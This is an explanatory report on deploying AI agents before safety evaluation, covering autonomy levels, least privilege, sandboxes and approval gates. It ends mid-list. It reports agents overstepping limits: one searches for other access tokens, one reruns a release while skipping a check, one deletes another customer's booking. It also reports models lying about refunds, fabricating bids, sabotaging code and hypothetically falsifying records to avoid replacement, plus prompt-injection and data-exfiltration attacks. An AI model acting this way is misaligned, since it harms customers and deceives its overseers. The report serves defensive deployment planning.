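# Deploying AI agents before they have been evaluated for safety: autonomy levels, privilege separation and approval gates

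## What an AI agent is, how it can do harm, and what limits it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can choose actions and carry them out through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps going until it finishes the task or needs a person's help. If it has access to a company's files, databases or payment system, it can change what it finds there. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, states that such systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

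Organisations often deploy agents that have no published safety evaluation, meaning a documented test of whether the agent causes harm, not how capable it is. Most of the measures that can substitute for one come from older computer security. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) draw on principles that date back to a 1975 paper by J.H. Saltzer and M.D. Schroeder, and find that some apply to agents much less well than others.

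### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model takes in text and produces text. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. Tools are services the agent can use, such as email or an expense system. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines the files and networks it can reach.

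Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that a service accepts as proof of who is calling. The six agencies warn that organisations leave agents' keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Anyone who steals such a key can act under the agent's name, and the logs will look normal.

The model acts on the payment system or the database only through tool calls, which are short structured requests that name a tool and give the details of the action. The harness reads each request, runs any checks its builders included, attaches the credential and passes the call to the service. The result goes back into the model's context (the text it works from), and the model picks the next step. Because the harness is ordinary software that sits between the model's output and any effect in the world, a deployer can build limits into it.

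Testing the model is therefore not the same as testing the agent. One model can behave very differently under different prompts, tools, memory and loops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out.

### A refund, call by call

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her $38 back. The shop uses an agent to handle such messages. Before the agent took its first ticket, the shop had to find out what testing it had been through and set its autonomy level, which is how much it does without a person. The scale runs from the user as operator to the user as observer. To handle this customer's message, the agent makes five tool calls.

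1. **Read the ticket.** The ticket tool returns the customer's message. Anyone can write to the shop, so this is text from a stranger. A careful shop keeps the component that reads it apart from the power to pay.
2. **Look up the order.** The order database shows that she paid $38 nine days ago. If the agent's credential opens only this customer's orders, and only for reading, a slip at this point produces a wrong answer and no damage.
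3. **Check the refund policy.** The policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days. Nothing enforces it yet. It is one more piece of text in the model's context.
4. **Issue the refund.** This is the first call that moves money. The payment service can refuse any sum above the price of the order, and the harness can hold the call until a clerk, or a separate model acting as an automated reviewer, allows it.
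5. **Tell the customer.** The agent sends an email and closes the ticket. A rule in the mail system can restrict the recipient to the address on the order, which closes one route for leaking other customers' records.

Isolating the machine the agent runs on and monitoring the agent both apply to all five calls. Monitoring requires a log the agent cannot edit and a way to stop the run. Someone at the shop must also be accountable if the refund is wrong.

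Digital Today reports one such error, described by Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president: a customer service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. This is an anecdote rather than an incident report, but it is the failure one would expect at the fourth call if the policy exists only as text.

### Four causes of a harmful action

In March 2026 Anthropic's engineers published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which lists reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It concerns a coding agent and draws on the company's internal log of incidents.

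The first category is overeager help, in which the agent understands what the user wants but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens it might use. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on press reports of a case outside software development, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The directorate treats this as specification gaming, the pursuit of a goal through a loophole that defeats the user's intention. Of the categories on Anthropic's list, it is closest to overeager help, because the user wanted a place in the class and had not asked for anyone else to lose one.

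An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. It may think that a shared resource is a test copy, or that somebody else's branch of the code is its own. In a borderline case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. The shop's agent might similarly refund the wrong one of two customers called Nguyen.

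In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads, and these divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching an inbox reads an email containing a command to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A refund agent reads text from strangers all day, so prompt injection is the cause of harm its owner should worry about most.

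The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. For example, a refund agent might falsify its records to avoid being replaced. Anthropic wrote in March that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests for it. That statement now needs some qualification, because *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents.

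Results from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business run by the firm Andon Labs, are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 made more money there than its rivals, and Inc. quotes Andon Labs as listing "lying to customers about refunds" among the model's methods. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that its successor, Claude Opus 5, set a record mean balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. The article cautions that a simulation does not prove the model would act this way in a live business. Because the benchmark scores models on profit, one can read the lying as the model pursuing the operator's goal too hard rather than a private goal of its own, though a customer denied a refund is harmed either way.

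The cause often matters little to the deployer either, because it may not be visible. Anthropic notes that overeager behaviour looks like sensible problem-solving, with no hostile reasoning to catch. The company responds to all four causes by blocking the action. This helps anyone running an unevaluated agent, because they can block its actions without diagnosing the model.

The list has a gap because it assumes that the person giving the orders is honest. That is reasonable for a programmer using an agent on her own machine, but much less so for a shop whose agent takes requests from customers. A customer can mislead the agent by lying about a broken kettle, without using hidden instructions. The six agencies describe a hypothetical insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Security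 engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a person with few privileges gets a program with many to act for him.

### Five controls

**Least privilege** is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. Such policies usually block any access they do not list. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents, by contrast, typically have the same access to every tool whether or not the task calls for it.

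**Privilege separation** splits a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the power to do damage. In the shop, one model could read the customer's message and fill in a form with an order number and a reason. A second component, which holds the payment credential, would receive only the form.

**Separation of duties** means that whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. The six agencies use the phrase more loosely to mean dividing a system into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", which overlaps with privilege separation. They come closer to the strict sense when they advise that high-stakes actions should require both agreement among several agents and approval by a human.

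A **sandbox** is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can touch. An **approval gate** is a point where the system holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

| Control | Causes it is meant to stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
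| Least privilege | All four, wherever the action needs access the task does not | Any harm within the access granted, such as a refund to the wrong customer |
| Privilege separation | Prompt injection | Overeager help, honest mistakes and misalignment in the part that holds the power; false facts entered in the form |
| Separation of duties | All four, if the approver judges independently | An approver who relies on the proposer's account, or a second model that the same injected text misleads |
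| Sandbox | All four, outside the systems the task requires | Misuse of the systems the agent must reach to do its job |
| Approval gate | All four, for the actions it holds | Actions nobody thought to list; reviewers who miss the danger or have stopped paying attention |

Mistakes the agent makes while doing its proper job are the hardest to stop. If both Nguyens paid $38 and the agent refunds the wrong one, the refund is still within its access, the sandbox and the price limit. Only a reviewer who checks the name against the ticket will catch the mistake. If no one catches it, the shop has to be able to get the money back.

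### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop could require approval for refunds above $100 in two ways that look the same on paper. It could write into the agent's standing instructions that it must never refund more than $100 without asking, or it could set the payment service to reject any refund above $100 that lacks a clerk's approval.

The model receives the written instruction as text, along with the policy, the order record and the customer's message, and its next output depends on all of them. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that training a model never to do something only makes it likely to refrain, with a probability that varies with the input and the context. They contrast this with a processor protection that marks a region of memory as data, so that the chip will not run its contents as a program, however cleverly an attacker has written them. If a guard correctly refuses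 99% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred tickets has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures.

The payment service, by contrast, never reads the ticket and only compares a number with 100. A permission enforced outside the model therefore limits the model even when it doesn't follow the instructions in its prompt.

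Product descriptions can leave it unclear whether a rule is a sentence in a prompt or a check in code. Anthropic's guide defines the harness as the instructions and guardrails under which a model operates, and gives as examples flagging any expense over a hundred dollars and never submitting a claim without the user's confirmation. Either rule could be implemented in either way, so a buyer has to ask which was used.

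An agent must also be unable to remove its own limits. In another case from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. The six agencies advise that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

The check must also happen on every call, a principle known as complete mediation. The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical support agent that looks up customer accounts and is set up using ordinary shortcuts. Its owner grants it broad access at start-up and adds an outside scheduling component without a proper review. The agent also keeps relying on permissions it obtained earlier, so an attacker who takes over the component is able to move on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

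A weakness of enforced limits is that somebody has to write them in advance, in terms a machine can check. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. It should have permission to use only that issue's page and comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different permission. A developer can set a phone app's permissions once because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task can change with each request. If a language model drafts the permissions to keep up, the policy itself becomes probabilistic. Some facts are also beyond what the enforcing system can check. The payment service, for example, cannot tell whether the kettle was really broken. Agents therefore still need instructions to guide their judgement within the limits, which restrict how much harm a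 bad judgement can do.

### Useful now, not shown to be safe

Better evidence about agents would make these choices easier, but little exists. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and that companies test their own systems with their own methods, without independent verification. The six agencies report that the results of agent security evaluations can change with small differences in wording, and that the evaluations only partly capture real conditions. They advise that, until evaluation methods mature, organisations should confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

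Many organisations will find that advice hard to follow, because the tasks where an agent saves the most work tend to involve customers' data, money or production systems. When an agent is useful now but nobody has shown it to be safe, decision-makers have to settle what it can access, which of its actions to hold back, and what evidence would justify relaxing those limits.

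## Finding out what safety testing an agent has had

A shop that wants to buy a refund agent can start with what the vendor has published. The most useful document is a system card for the agent itself, in which the developer describes what the agent can do, how it was tested and what risks were found. If there isn't one, the vendor may have published results from internal safety tests, reports by outside testers, a description of the sandbox or a record of past incidents.

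OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has roughly the right scope because it describes the agent together with its remote browser, a terminal with limited network access and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive, which is close to what a customer runs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex and separates the product's protections, such as the sandbox and network limits, from the model's safety training. A company that runs the same model in its own harness still has the safety training but not the product's sandbox.

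### What developers have published

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched for such records on 30 prominent agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be general-purpose, open to the public and able to make at least three tool calls on its own. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields per agent, using only information public by the end of 2025, and ran no tests themselves. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the drafts. Only 23% replied, and four offered substantive comments.

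| What the researchers found | Agents |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
| No published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| No published information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 of 30 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 of 30 |
| Safety evaluations of the agent, among the 13 rated most autonomous | 4 of 13 |

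The four agents with system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* names the same four as the ones that disclose safety evaluations among the 13 most autonomous agents. Four may be too many, because elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code points to the card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, and that card has a section on agentic misuse.

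These figures count publications, so an agent with no published report may still have been tested. The researchers wrote "None found" when they saw no public information and "None" only for confirmed absence. For example, HubSpot had a security firm try to break into Breeze, the agent builder it sells, but has published neither the method nor the results. Other vendors may have test reports that they show only to customers, and a buyer can ask for them.

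The incident count has the opposite weakness, because an agent that nobody has examined has no recorded incidents. The count also changes over time. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from February 2026, listed five agents with known incidents or concerns, while the current version of the paper lists eight.

Developers have published more since the Index's cut-off. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several cards and addenda for its GPT-6 models, including one with an update dated October 29, 2026. None of the recent titles mentions an agent product, but a model's card can include tests with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well three models resisted known prompt injections. The flagship, Sol, scored 1.000 on attacks through connectors and 0.910 on stronger attacks through search and function calls. If the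 score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in eleven of the stronger attacks succeeded.

In August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks delivered directly in chat, and more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. A refund agent reads its tickets through a tool, so its owner should look for the failure rate on attacks delivered that way. Anthropic also publishes injection results, and VentureBeat reports that its card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time.

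These disclosures come from companies that already led the Index on safety reporting. The disclosures help much less with products that other firms have built on those companies' models, and many businesses buy such products.

### Why a test of the model does not cover the agent

Many safety benchmarks put questions to a bare model and grade the answers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) challenges the assumption that such answers predict an agent's behaviour. In a questionnaire the model reads a short, fixed description of a hypothetical situation, whereas an agent works in a changing environment and acts on it. The paper describes its arguments and evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

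*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest experiment on this question, found mixed results. It tested six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and then inside three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored responses. Two of the harnesses each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent.

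The remaining harness, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers and merges their replies. It cut the average by 7.3 points. Gringras points to the splitting step, which dropped the multiple-choice options, so the workers answered a different kind of question. The effect also varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

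A harness may leave a model's scores almost unchanged, but a buyer cannot tell beforehand whether a particular harness will. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. These four benchmarks grade what a model writes, so even testing the buyer's exact configuration on them would not show what the model would do with a payment credential.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports paired tests in a simulated financial setting, comparing a model limited to text with the same model given tools it could operate. The prompts and policies stayed the same, but access to tools changed the model's safety profile. The study counted attempted violations separately from those that took effect, and found that outside guardrails can prevent visible harm while the attempts continue. Although the evidence covers only one simulated domain, it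 gives buyers a good reason to ask how many harmful actions the guardrails blocked, because those actions would take effect in a deployment without the same guardrails.

### What changes the risk after the test

A developer tests a model once, or once per version, and the customer then adds things the testers never saw, such as new tools, broader credentials and custom instructions. OpenAI tests whether GPT-5.6 asks for confirmation before high-risk actions during computer use, but it lets customers supply their own confirmation policy. A good score under OpenAI's policy is little evidence of how the model will behave under a customer's looser one.

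Connecting an agent to company data gives an attacker something to steal. VentureBeat describes an attack on Cowork, an Anthropic agent, in which injected instructions got the agent to send private data out through Anthropic's own service address, which the sandbox permitted. PromptArmor, which tested the attack, succeeded with both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Part of the vulnerability was in the list of permitted addresses, which a test of the model alone would not have examined.

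Memory can make a good test result unreliable, even without an attacker. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent could save a note for later sessions. The researchers then loaded these notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, where a careful agent would have found a reason to check before acting.

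Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of runs. With notes, the rate rose to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet and between 35% and 58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The notes came only from coding, yet they had about as large an effect in everyday tasks. Liang and colleagues chose situations where the remembered permission did not apply, so these figures do not estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary work. They do show that a vendor can miss the problem by starting every test with an empty memory.

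Reading the notes is not a reliable check either. A model judge rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction, but breadth did not consistently predict which agents would act unsafely. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a test using everyday assistance tasks, also found that agents rely too readily on their memory and the results of their tools.

Event triggers change who can start an agent. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. GitHub now lets users start its cloud agents through comments, and SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) warns that this widens the group of people who can start them. If the vendor tested only requests typed by an employee, the results do not cover a run that begins when a stranger's email arrives.

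Information can be lost when an agent hands work to sub-agents. In Gringras's check of the map-reduce harness, 75 of 150 questions contained answer options before the split, but no worker position received them in more than five cases. A refund limit in the main agent's instructions could fail to reach the sub-agents in the same way, although Gringras did not test this.

The model behind an agent can also change. In July 2025 OpenAI described ChatGPT Agent as a model in the same family as its o3. By the end of that year, the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry listed the available models as GPT-5.1, two forms of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Anyone relying on the July system card would have needed to ask whether OpenAI had repeated the tests. HubSpot selects the model for Breeze automatically, so its customers may not notice a change. Developers can publish new test results with an update, as OpenAI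 did for jailbreaks and prompt injection when it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026. But tests repeated by the model's developer still don't cover the customer's tools and data.

### How deployment comes to precede evaluation

The pace of releases partly explains this. Developers released or made major agentic updates to 24 of the Index's 30 agents in 2024 and 2025. An outside evaluation that takes several months may describe a version that customers no longer use.

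Safety tests also become outdated as models improve. OpenAI replaced one set of its standard safety evaluations with harder ones because its models were scoring so close to the maximum that differences were hard to detect. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, stated in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR was measuring capability, but safety testers who need long, realistic tasks are likely to face the same limit.

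A developer tests the model, a platform company adds tools and a workflow builder, and the customer supplies the data and permissions. Buyers often assume that someone further up this chain has tested the agent for safety, but platform companies often leave the guardrails to the customer, who may not realize this. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

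Security certificates can strengthen the false impression. Of the 30 agents, 25 document at least one compliance standard, so a buyer will usually find something reassuring on a vendor's website. Standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover how a company protects data and runs its systems. They matter when choosing a supplier, but an auditor can approve a company's practices without checking whether its agent refunds the right customer.

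### When it makes sense to deploy early

OpenAI defends what it calls iterative deployment, starting with cautious safeguards and adjusting them as real use reveals problems. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but one of its tests does depend on data from earlier use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. Among other results, the method predicted 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5.5, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

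No laboratory could have built that test without records of how people use the product. But those records came from chat, where the usual failure is a bad answer. Learning from failures does far more harm when each one is a wrong payment or a deleted database, and the people harmed may not be the ones who chose to deploy the agent.

For a low-risk task, a full evaluation may not be worth the money. The shop could let the agent draft replies for a clerk to send, with no payment credential and no access to other customers' orders. A poor draft wastes a minute of the clerk's time. That reasoning stops applying once the shop lets the same software send the replies itself or issue refunds.

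### Questions to ask a vendor

Some vendors will share unpublished details of their safety testing under a confidentiality agreement, so it is worth asking before treating an agent as untested. The answers should include the version tested, the test date and the tools that testers connected to the agent.

| Question | What a documented answer warrants | What a vague or missing answer warrants |
|---|---|---|
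| What safety tests have you run on this agent, with its tools connected? | Use on the kinds of task the tests covered, with similar tools and permissions | Low-risk, reversible work only. A card for the model alone helps to choose a model but does not justify wider access |
| Who outside the company has tested it, and what did they find? | More confidence in the vendor's own results, within the scope of the outside test | No extra confidence from a tester's name or a security certificate |
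| How often do prompt injections succeed, by which route and after how many attempts? | An estimate of the risk for the routes tested, if attackers could adapt | No combination of text from strangers with private data or payments |
| How many harmful actions did the agent attempt, including those your guardrails blocked? | Reliance on those guardrails, if the buyer will run the same ones | The assumption that attempts will continue wherever a guardrail is missing |
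| Where does the agent run, and which files and addresses can it reach? | Reliance on the sandbox for those limits, after checking them | A sandbox of the buyer's own, or no deployment near sensitive systems |
| What does it remember between sessions, and did you test it with memory switched on? | Memory for the kinds of task tested | Memory switched off, or the agent kept away from high-stakes tasks |
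| What can start a run, and do approvals also apply to automatic runs and sub-agents? | Automatic runs for the triggers tested | Runs that only a named employee can start |
| Which model version does it use, and will you tell us before it changes? | Continued reliance on the results until the version changes | An expiry date on every test result |
| What incidents have you had, and what did you change afterwards? | Some confidence that the vendor finds and repairs faults | No credit for a clean record, unless the vendor can show that someone was looking |

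## Choosing how much the agent may do without a person

Once the shop knows what testing its agent has had, it has to decide when a person will take part in the agent's work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. It divides autonomy into five levels, each named after the user's remaining role.

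Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. ARC adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

### One email agent at five levels

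Suppose an office manager asks an email agent to deal with the morning's messages from suppliers. The request, the model and the tools are the same at every autonomy level.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent asks the user | What the email agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user, with help on request | Before any action of its own | Suggests a reply to the email she has open. She edits and sends it |
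| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, on separate tasks | Often, throughout the work | Answers delivery queries while she handles a price dispute. She can take over any reply |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, which revises its plan after feedback | The agent | When it needs her knowledge or preferences | Asks what she wants from the price dispute, then writes and sends the replies. She can pause it or request changes |
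| 4. Approver | The agent | The agent | When it is stuck, or before actions that need approval | Answers routine messages alone, but stops before accepting a new price |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent | Never | Answers everything, including the price offer. She can read the log or switch the agent off |

At level 3 the agent asks the manager what she wants from the supplier, while at level 4 it chooses a counteroffer itself and asks her only to approve or reject it. She can approve it without thinking, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem. They also warn that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

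The "user" in this scale can be another AI agent. An email agent could work at level 2 with a scheduling agent as its collaborator, and no person would see their messages. A company that relies on a level for human oversight therefore has to specify that the user is a person.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a highly capable agent can work at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task.

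They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. The shop can therefore make its refund agent safer by taking away a tool or involving a clerk more often. Taking away the tool is usually more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

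Feng and colleagues propose "assisted evaluation" to verify a developer's claim about an agent's level. Testers first run the agent alone, then add approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it reaches a set success rate. The least help that achieves this rate determines the level.

The result would show how much help the agent needs to finish the work, which is a poor guide to how much supervision it should have. If the required success rate were 95%, a refund agent that pays the wrong customer once in fifty cases would pass without help and receive level 5.

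Their proposal for autonomy certificates is more useful to a deployer. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. A company can apply the same rule to its own approvals without waiting for a certifying body.

### The levels of agents on the market

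Staufer and colleagues used the five levels to rate the agents in the AI Agent Index. They put chat assistants at levels 1 to 3, because these usually carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. They put browser agents at levels 4 to 5. For example, a user who gives Perplexity's Comet browser a task cannot easily steer it until it finishes.

One product can cover several autonomy levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4, and Staufer and colleagues warn that its users may not anticipate which requests will lead to actions with real consequences.

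Enterprise agent software works at autonomy levels 1 to 2 while an employee configures an agent by choosing its triggers and tools on a visual canvas. After deployment, the agent often works at levels 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose agents can start in response to an event, such as a new email or a changed database record, and carry out the task with no human involvement. The six include Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise and IBM watsonx.

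The people who sign off on an agent can easily miss a later increase in its autonomy. They typically see a demonstration in which an employee starts each run, watches the result and corrects it. Later somebody connects the agent to the support inbox, and incoming messages start runs that no employee watches. Because the model, the tools and the contract stay the same, nothing prompts a new security review. A sign-off should therefore state the level of autonomy at which the agent will run and list the events that may start it.

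Some agents may lack even the off-switch that Feng and colleagues expect at level 5. For four agents, the Index found no documented way to stop a run. These include HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, all of which companies use to build automated workflows. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

### How much autonomy users grant

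Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The rest come from agents that customers built on its models, where it can examine only individual tool calls.

Half of all Claude Code turns, the stretches of work between one stop and the next, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The growth was among the very longest turns. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes by early January. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

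Users also let Claude Code run with full auto-approval more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of the time for those with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% for those who had reached 750. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

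That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people can interrupt only the runs they are watching, which rules out most runs triggered by an email at night.

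Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls by the customers' agents involved a person in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. A Claude model classified the calls, and it tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can often test a change and reverse it. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the shop's agent does on every ticket.

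### Why success on long tasks does not show safety

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Claude Code's longest turns grew steadily, without jumping at each new model release, so better models alone probably do not explain the growth. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

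Anthropic warns that METR's figure is not directly comparable with its own. METR measured how long a task would take a person, whereas Anthropic timed the agent. METR's tests also had no human interaction and no real-world consequences.

The overhang claim is reasonable if "handle" means finishing the work, but that does not imply the agent would be safe with less supervision. METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate, so the agent fails half of such tasks, and the estimate does not measure what a failure would damage. An agent can also cause harm while completing its task, for instance by using a credential that nobody meant it to have.

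Longer runs also create more chances for harm. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of doing damage, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action is about 1% over ten actions and about 39% over 500. To show that an agent can safely work for longer, a developer would have to measure harmful actions per run under actual deployment conditions.

### Should any agent run with no person involved?

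Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and found no clear benefit from giving it up entirely.

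Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on who controls the code. At the four lower levels of their scale, developers decide which functions the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that creates new functions may open routes that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

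Their analysis is based on reasoning about published material and does not measure how often agents cause harm at each level. It still identifies a weakness in any safety plan that relies on a fixed list of functions.

The counterargument is that an agent can safely work without a person if the task is bounded and software outside the model enforces the limits. Feng and colleagues think level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. They also say that human intervention can make results worse when the material is too complex for the user to understand. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) supports the case for enforced limits. It describes a system that works out which permissions an agent needs when a task arrives and issues credentials only for those, so the agent has no others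 to misuse, however capable it becomes.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "fully autonomous". A refund agent that uses five fixed tools without human involvement is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Mitchell and colleagues would call it a multi-step agent, one step below the kind they oppose, because people still decide what functions exist. Factual claims conflict for the same reason. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although the Index puts several commercial products at level 5.

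Coding agents are the hard case because they are built to write and run new code. Whether Mitchell and colleagues' objection applies to one depends on how well its sandbox contains it. In the attack on Anthropic's Cowork, private data left through an address that the sandbox permitted, which shows that a sandbox can enforce its limits even when those limits are badly chosen.

The reply is sound for narrow, reversible tasks, provided that the deployer has tested the limits. It does not justify letting an agent work unattended when the access it needs for its task would also let it do serious harm. It also does not cover agents that can extend their own tools or permissions, and Mitchell and colleagues have the better argument about those.

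### Setting a level for each type of action

Feng and colleagues describe the levels without prescribing which tasks belong at each. A single level for the whole refund agent would be too strict for looking up an order or too loose for deleting an account. The shop can instead set a level for each type of action:

1. **List the actions by tool call.** "Handles refunds" is too broad, because it covers reading, drafting and paying.
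2. **Check whether the shop can undo the action.** An action counts as reversible only if the shop can restore things itself, without relying on a customer's goodwill.
3. **Work out its reach.** This means the people, money and records that the agent could affect, including through repeated calls.
4. **Estimate how soon someone would notice a mistake.** A backup that the shop keeps for 30 days is no help if the customer complains after 60.
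5. **Weigh the evidence.** Tests count if they covered this action, with these tools and permissions.
6. **Set the level and write it down.** The worst answer to steps 2 to 4 sets the highest level the shop should allow. Weak evidence means starting below it. The record should name the person responsible, the permitted triggers and the changes that would require a new decision.

Applied to an agent with no published safety evaluation, the procedure gives these starting levels:

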